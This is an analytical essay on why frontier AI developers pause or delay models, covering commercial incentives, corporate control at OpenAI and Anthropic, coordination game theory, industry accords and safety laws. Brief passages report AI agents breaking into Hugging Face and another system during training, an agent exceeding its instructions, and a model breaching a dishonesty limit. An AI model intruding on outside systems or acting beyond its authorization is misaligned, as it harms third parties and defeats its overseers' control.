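Liability, by contrast, gave OpenAI a reason to pause. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI knew that its models could harm other companies during training, before it had sold anything. A similar intrusion into a government system could have led to prosecutions or new laws. OpenAI also risked losing staff, if Freedman was right that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Given these risks, pausing may well have hurt OpenAI less than continuing, and someone who listed them after the July attack could have predicted at least the August pause.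 The method worked better here than in the Pentagon case because a recent accident had made one of the risks visible.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is harder to interpret. Customers don't want an agent that does things they never authorized, so even a company with no interest in safety might have held it back. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, which limited the loss. By late October Mowshowitz was waiting for a version 6.2, so the decision may end up delaying OpenAI's next release by no more than a few months.

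### Can an incentive explanation be wrong?

In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic is. He listed conduct that looked to him like an ordinary race for power, including about $500 billion in computing deals, the weaker pledge in version 3.0 of its safety policy, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered with his own list, which included the delay of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and aggressive filtering of biological information. Mowshowitz describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that the items on Amodei's list were expensive.

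Amodei also pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these examples. Refusing the Pentagon could be a way to recruit, and delaying Mythos could be a way to advertise its power. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". If warning about a model counts as advertising and staying silent counts as hiding something, no conduct could be evidence against an ulterior motive. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of Amodei's examples were schemes, though he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

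The five decisions below show how far a wide reading of incentives can stretch.

| Decision | Forecast from sales alone | A wider reason to do it | A wider reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Accept | Keeping and recruiting researchers | Other customers may be scared off |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Continue | Resignations, and liability after Hugging Face | Anthropic wasn't pausing |
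| OpenAI pauses more in September | Continue | Another escape could end in a government system | Investors were considering new funding |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Customers dislike agents that exceed instructions | Opus 5.5 had just come out |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Start in November | Standing with staff and legislators | New shareholders expect growth |

Forecasting from sales alone gave the wrong answer for every decision in the table. However, the table includes these decisions because they cost the companies money, and it omits the many models that companies released as soon as they could. Forecasting from sales may therefore still be right most of the time as a default, but as a strict rule it is testable and has failed.

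The wide reading of commercial incentives, which includes reputation, liability and recruitment, can explain whichever choice the company makes. If it fits a pause and a release equally well, a pause is no evidence for it. These incentives are real, and leaving them out would have meant missing the August pause. But they are useful for forecasting only if the forecaster decides beforehand how much weight to give each one.

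One way to test whether a particular incentive explains a company's decision is to ask what else would be true if it did. A company that holds back a model to improve its reputation would be expected to announce that it had done so. The public learned from a newspaper report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, which counts somewhat against reputation as the main reason but leaves liability and product quality as possible explanations. If companies pause because they fear lawsuits, pauses should mostly follow incidents with outside victims. OpenAI says its September pause followed an unauthorized query to a chatbot. That would be a minor reason to sue, so OpenAI's account fits caution somewhat better than liability. Liability is more plausible on the Associated Press's account, which involves government websites.

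Forecasters can use Anthropic's delayed training run to test whether sales or safety concerns dominate its decisions, if they write down their probabilities now. Suppose a competitor releases a clearly better model before Anthropic is satisfied with its security. A forecaster who thinks sales dominate should predict that Anthropic will start training on schedule in January, while one who thinks safety concerns dominate should give a substantial chance to a further delay. Both will have to rely on Anthropic for the start date, but the company now has shareholders who can sue if it misleads them about the date.

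## Who can overrule a chief executive

Anthropic's new shareholders can sue over a false statement, but they can't vote its chief executive out. Shareholders at most listed companies can, because they elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Frontier developers have mostly given that power to someone else. A forecaster needs to know who holds it, because investors' impatience with a delayed model matters a lot if they choose the board, whereas if the founders choose it, investors can complain or sell their shares but can't force a release.

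A forecaster also needs to know whether anyone has used the power to overrule a chief executive against resistance, and whether the decision lasted. OpenAI's board had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within five days.

### Five days at OpenAI

A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On Friday, November 17, the last four removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. They explained publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned the same day.

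Over the weekend Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor, and several venture capital firms pressed for Altman's return. The board's first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, also supported him, so on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the firing.

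Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the employees who wanted Altman back held valuable equity. Investors had been about to buy some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put that sale at risk.

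In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had misled the board and sometimes lied to it. As examples, she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after the CSET report he had lied to other directors to get her off the board. Altman replied that he disagreed very significantly with her recollection. Taylor, by then chairman, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

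So the crisis wasn't a straightforward vote on whether to slow down, though people often remember it as one. It does show that a board's legal authority gives it little power if the staff can leave together and a rich partner will hire them. Toner and McCauley later concluded in The Economist that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. But the board had also refused to explain itself in any detail. If it had published its evidence on the first day, some employees might not have signed the letter, though we can't tell from a single case how much difference that would have made.

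### What OpenAI's foundation controls

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit parent would have received shares but lost control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

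OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation has a special right to appoint and replace the company's directors, which doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal on several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
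- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, this gives Kolter's committee more direct power over a release than the old board had, since it can stop a model without firing anyone. But the foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, including Altman, so the foundation's board is unlikely to overrule the company's. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board.

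It is also unclear from press accounts whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026. Until someone reports that it stopped a release the executives wanted, a forecaster should give its veto only modest weight. The attorneys general have a better record. After they became involved, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and five months later it completed a deal that kept that control. But they were concerned with the charity's assets and mission, and they may be much less willing to intervene over one model.

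### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The firing at OpenAI worried Anthropic's investors and customers. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that the same thing couldn't happen at his company, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, said that the company wanted stability but that she could still imagine a repeat there, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

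Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this was not enough, because the law lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance those interests. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to elect some of the directors.

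*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. The trust would also get advance notice of certain major decisions. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust can now elect and remove four of seven directors, but Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, answered "Kinda" when he asked whether it really elects most of the board.

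The listing in November 2026 added other holders of power. Each class of share carries different rights:

| Share class | Who holds it | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Who fills four of the seven board seats |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes, including those for the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |
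| A | The public, staff and founders | The remaining 49.9% of ordinary votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

Dario Amodei is one of seven people who direct the founders' share by majority vote, so any four of them can decide an ordinary shareholder vote, even without him, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't one of the seven. Anthropic's reason for the arrangement, quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, is that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

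The founders' power should last a long time, because the special share lapses about three years after fewer than three co-founders remain at the company (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*). The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover (Reuters, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

### A dispute over delaying a model

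If Anthropic's safety staff want two more months to test a new model, and the founders and the trust agree to wait, outside shareholders don't have the votes to stop them. Shareholders can sell, and Tallarita told NPR that a falling share price would give investors reasons to press the company. Stavros Gadinis, of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, said that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay Mythos. He added that they "felt they were leading the pack" at the time, so the same people might choose differently if they were behind.

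The case is harder if the trustees want the delay and Amodei wants to release. The trust can't give him orders, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can't dismiss him either, because it acts only through the directors it elects. The trustees would first have to learn of the problem and persuade their four directors. Those four could then outvote the other three and tell Amodei to wait, or replace him if he refused. If the four sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace them, but by then the model might already be on sale.

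The trust's majority is also narrow, at four of seven seats. Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, cautions that one of those four is "trickier" than the rest. If the trust couldn't freely choose who fills that seat, it would fully control only three.

If the trust prevailed, the founders could try to abolish it. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Tallarita described a possible alliance of founders and employees to "neutralize" the trustees' control. Mowshowitz also concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Both descriptions suggest that this shareholder vote works differently from an ordinary one, because the founders would not need any employees if their 50.1% counted in full.

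The employees' special votes may decide such a contest. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic allots these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes would therefore be those who pledged the most, probably including early staff, who had more to pledge. They may care more than average about the mission, and they personally lose less from a delay because they have pledged shares away. But a charity gets less when the share price falls, so even an unselfish employee could have a reason to want the release.

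All seven founders must agree to dissolve the trust, so a single objection is enough to save it. How much protection this gives depends on how independently they decide. With a 90% chance each of voting to dissolve it, all seven would do so only 48% of the time if they decided independently (0.9⁷), but 90% of the time if they always voted together. The seven left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, which makes the higher figure more realistic once most of them want the trust gone.

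| Who wants the delay | Who wants to release | Probable winner under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and trust | Outside shareholders | Those who want the delay |
| Trust | Most founders, but not all seven | The trust, if its directors act together |
| Trust | All seven founders and most employee votes | The founders |
| Trust | All seven founders, without the employees | The trust, if the founders do need employee votes |
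| Founders and employees | Trust | The founders |

The last row is more plausible than it may sound. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the trustees in July 2026 as the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, with a fifth still to come. In 2023 the trustees had included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds might well be less worried about a model than the people who built it.

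Employees could also affect the outcome without any formal power. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no vote, but they helped get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat in support of either side. Knowing this, Anthropic's trustees might never start a dispute they expected to lose, and outsiders would see no sign of the disagreement.

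### Has the trust ever said no?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued, well before the listing, that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It said that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust and that the company hadn't published the details. The prospectus has since disclosed many of those details, but stockholders' power over the trust is still a concern because founders and employees are stockholders too.

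The trust has used its right to choose directors. No public record shows that it has removed one, or that its directors have overruled Amodei. The best available test is from February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge. Earlier versions of its safety framework required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, but Anthropic still withdrew the pledge. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or objected without success. The directors they had chosen weren't yet a majority of the board, so the episode is only weak evidence of what the trust would do now.

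Reuters reports that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the company's trust controls most of the board, and that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. If the trust elected a director whom she and the other founders opposed, forecasters would have their first good evidence that the trust is independent of them.

### Google, Meta and xAI

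None of the other three has an outside body with a comparable claim on the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half the votes at Alphabet through shares with ten votes each. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, therefore needs their support, and Google DeepMind's leaders need his. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly so that Google alone would not control its most powerful AI. Google refused, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021.

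Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 60% of the shareholder votes, so shareholders can't remove him without his consent. Other investors have tried for years to change the company's policies at annual meetings, and Meta resisted their proposals about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to Reuters, but in response to pressure from outside the shareholder votes.

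xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose own listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Musk. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, and the public learned of it only when CNBC reported it more than a year later. A commitment in a company's legal form can disappear as quietly as one in a blog post if the person who made it also controls the votes.

### Forecasts that control can support

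Control structures are most useful for ruling out outcomes. An activist investor won't force Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX to release a model sooner, and a shareholder revolt won't remove Amodei, Zuckerberg or Musk while the present rules last. If Anthropic's founders want to delay a model and the trust doesn't object, a forecaster can largely ignore angry shareholders when estimating whether the delay will hold. Commentators often assume otherwise, believing that a company is no longer free to wait once its shares are listed.

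The same rules are almost no help in predicting whether the founders will want the delay, because founder control protects cautious and reckless decisions equally. Someone forecasting Meta's next release should therefore study Zuckerberg's past choices, and someone forecasting Anthropic's should study its seven founders, who have seldom disagreed in public.

A safety body's power to veto a release doesn't justify a forecast that it will block one. For outsiders to see Anthropic's trust stop a model by the end of 2027, the trustees would have to disagree with the founders, the directors they appointed would have to act in time, the decision would have to stand despite the response to it, and someone would have to disclose it. Each step is plausible, but putting the probability of all four above a few percent would require evidence of an actual quarrel. The departure of a co-founder, the sudden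 removal of a trust-appointed director or a staff letter taking sides would each be a good reason to raise the estimate.

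## Agreements between rivals and duties set by law

Anthropic's founders can delay a model against the wishes of outside shareholders, but they can't make OpenAI or Google wait too. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the fact that no company slows down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this the classic prisoner's dilemma. But it may be a different game with nearly the same payoffs, in which companies that trust each other do slow down.

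### Two games with one payoff changed

Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both get 1, although both would have got 3 by slowing. Trust doesn't help, because a company that was certain its rival would slow down would still gain by racing.

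In the next table, racing while the other company slows is worth only 2. The racing company might fear an accident with its own model, for example, or expect regulators to punish it.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each company does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from slowing down and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Slowing down is better if p is above 1/2. A company that sees a 40% chance of its rival slowing down will race, even if it wants both to slow down.

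Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the general condition. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let a be a company's payoff if both slow down, b if it slows alone, c if it races alone, and d if both race. It should slow down if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Askell and colleagues concluded that five things favor cooperation: more trust (a higher p), more to gain from joint restraint (a higher a), less to lose by slowing alone (a higher b), less to gain by racing alone (a lower c), and more to lose from a joint race (a lower d). A prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once c falls below a. After that, any of these changes to the payoffs reduces the trust a company needs to cooperate. In the second table, the necessary p falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if a rises to 4, b rises to 0.5, c falls to 1, or d falls to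 0.5.

Repeated dealings also discourage cheating, because a company that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later. But Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. If AI speeds up AI research as much as the companies expect, retaliation may come too late to deter cheating.

Public statements are poor evidence of whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a company prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race. If a company knew that its rivals had stopped, it would stop too in an assurance game but keep going in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has said that it would pause if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would mean this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by saying it insincerely.

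The developers' conduct is more informative. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and Anthropic put off a training run in November, and neither made its decision conditional on a rival's. So slowing down alone, at least for a few weeks, can't have been as bad for them as both tables show. The games better describe a slowdown lasting many months.

### What an agreement would need

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how likely outsiders are to detect it. Suppose an agreement imposes a penalty F on a company that races while its rival slows, and outsiders detect this with probability q. In the first table, racing alone is then worth 4 − qF. The game becomes an assurance game when this value is below 3, which requires qF to be above 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if outsiders catch more than half of the cheating. If they catch a tenth of it, the penalty has to exceed 10.

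American industry has tried self-regulation with and without such penalties. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. People who study self-regulation generally consider the institute more successful, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, monitors its program and can impose sanctions.

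Agreements are harder with more parties. Under the payoffs in the second table, a company with one rival that is 80% likely to slow down has enough trust to slow down too. If it has four such rivals and needs all of them to slow down, the chance is only 41% (0.8⁴) when they decide independently, so it races. Agreements that start with two or three companies and let others join later avoid part of this problem, but companies that stay out can catch up.

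The last condition is that the agreement be legal. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court might treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. If the court saw no purpose except the restriction, the agreement would be illegal however good the motive. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Companies are therefore safer if they invest jointly in safety research and each set their own development timelines, but this leaves out a mutual promise to slow down, which is what they most need from each other.

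A safety argument may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Felstead (2026) raised the antitrust problem in June, soon after Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause. The legal risk makes joint restraint less attractive to every company, and a company that never wanted to slow down can cite it as a respectable excuse.

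### The Frontier Model Forum

Outsiders can ask the same questions about four arrangements that companies, their staff or the government have proposed or adopted, none of which carries a penalty.

| Arrangement | Frontier developers involved | Does it limit the pace of development? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | No | Mainly the members |
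| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Employees of those four companies | No, it requests tools for doing so | Nobody, since it contains no promise |
| Amodei's proposal for industry coordination, September 2026 | Leaders of four companies expressed support | Yes, if companies adopt it | Embedded evaluators |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | All five | No | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company |

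Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's members work on common safety practices and fund research. In March 2025 they announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

This is similar to the joint research that Askell and colleagues recommended, and it carries less antitrust risk than a slowdown because each member still decides alone what to train and release. By working together, the companies could learn how far to trust each other. But membership doesn't reduce what a company gains by racing, so it is almost no evidence that the company will hold back its next model.

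### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In their letter of July 28, 2026, the employees wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, although the letter is known as a call to do so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise described it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

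The list had 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Andrew Trask divided the early signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn, in a count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He found 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%), or about 4% overall. Jasmine Wang's later count of 1,386 would be about 5% of the staff at those three companies, so her guess of 8 to 10% for all frontier laboratories looks too high, unless she meant only technical staff.

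OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The letter therefore wasn't a staff revolt, but it does show each company that senior people at its rivals want the option of a joint slowdown, which might increase trust a little. The exception is xAI, which Mowshowitz noticed was conspicuously missing.

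Critics criticized the letter from both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. But he welcomed the letter's admission that society might need more time. Other critics saw any preparation for international control as a step toward tyranny. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, replied that most signers want AI to advance at least as fast as these critics want it to, and object only to a far greater acceleration.

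Endorsing the letter required very little of the companies, because it asked a government to prepare for something that might never happen. OpenAI had already said in June that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company can sincerely hold that view and still race its rivals until a government acts.

### Amodei's proposals for coordination

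On September 3, 2026, the main sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for governments (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted a framework that the companies would negotiate jointly and independent third parties could verify. The legislators thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe in time, but their statement couldn't protect the companies from federal antitrust law.

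Amodei proposed something similar nine days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Amodei also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment.

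Holland & Knight describe one possible limit, a checkpoint based on what a model can do. If a model can exploit software flaws at a certain rate, for example, it must pass named alignment tests before its developer trains or releases it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions.

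*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, describes an earlier version of the checkpoint idea. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain work on it and notifies the others, which pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. The scheme has four variants: public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all of them, and a legal requirement. A single auditor would help most with trust, because each company would know that the same people were applying the same tests to its rivals. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

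Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). But Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a finished model from customers doesn't address one of Amodei's worries, which was that AI would help to build its successors inside the company. Musk's support is therefore evidence about what xAI will release, at most, and not about what it will train.

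President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times dismissed the plan as an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance (Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that pacing would enrich Anthropic and other established companies, since new ones could not afford to comply with the rules. Amodei has written that the best method is regulation covering all American frontier companies, including those unwilling to cooperate. Such regulation would at least let public officials set the limits.

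The cartel objection is serious because companies that fix prices are also escaping a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues use price wars as an example of a race that hurts companies and helps customers, which is one reason antitrust law protects competition. We therefore can't tell from companies' wish to coordinate whether they are protecting the public or their profits. The terms of an agreement would be better evidence. A cartel would be a poor explanation for limits that apply only to dangerous capabilities, leave prices alone and let new companies join on equal terms, but a better one for limits on all training above a certain size.

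Amodei also proposed four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level includes a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, which Amodei compared to the arms control talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* pointed out that satellites can count missiles, but a data center training a new model looks from outside like one answering customers' questions. The article offered the 1963 nuclear test ban as a better comparison, since it didn't cover underground tests, which outsiders could not reliably detect.

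The same article describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four outcomes, each side would rather pause but fears that the other will cheat, as in an assurance game. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei wants to prevent a sprint by restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to the article, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. This result deserves only modest weight because it depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives forecasters a reason to watch what Chinese officials say about accidents.

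*How to pace the US frontier*, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, argues that slowing the American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal. If so, the US would lose less of its lead by slowing first, but only for as long as Chinese companies depend on American ones.

No joint limit on training had become public by the end of November 2026, when Amodei published his second essay and announced Anthropic's own delay. A forecaster who expected Altman and Musk's endorsements to produce a public agreement by then would have been wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. His essay was largely about legislation.

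### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on September 29 agreed on oversight but set no limit on speed. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

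The one-page document has four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they don't break into computer systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees them and receives the reports.

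The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also described it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

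The accord's main achievement is its membership. xAI, which did not sign the White House commitments of 2023 or help found the Frontier Model Forum, accepted the same text as the other four frontier developers. The accord's main weakness is verification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. With five auditors using five methods, a company can't easily tell whether another is as careful as it is. An independent committee may also do little to constrain Meta or xAI, because at each company one man controls the votes that elect the board.

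The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, so companies can comply fully and still race each other. It is mostly useful for predicting whether they will hire auditors. The first real test will be an unfavorable audit, because outsiders could then see whether the company publishes it and fixes the problem before its next release.

### How a promise becomes a duty

California was the first state to make AI companies keep their safety promises. Under SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They may change their frameworks, but must publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. They must also report critical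 safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

Two promises that companies broke or stretched in 2025 show the difference a legal duty makes. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, nobody could penalize it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could now sue a company that did this, and the company would have to show that an exception in its framework applied. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, but its promise to the White House set no deadline. SB 53 requires the report to come out before the model or at the same time.

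New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. These matter because a law requiring a company to follow its own framework is hard to enforce if only the company knows whether it did. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of what they have promised in their own policies.

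| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
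| Enforced by | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission |

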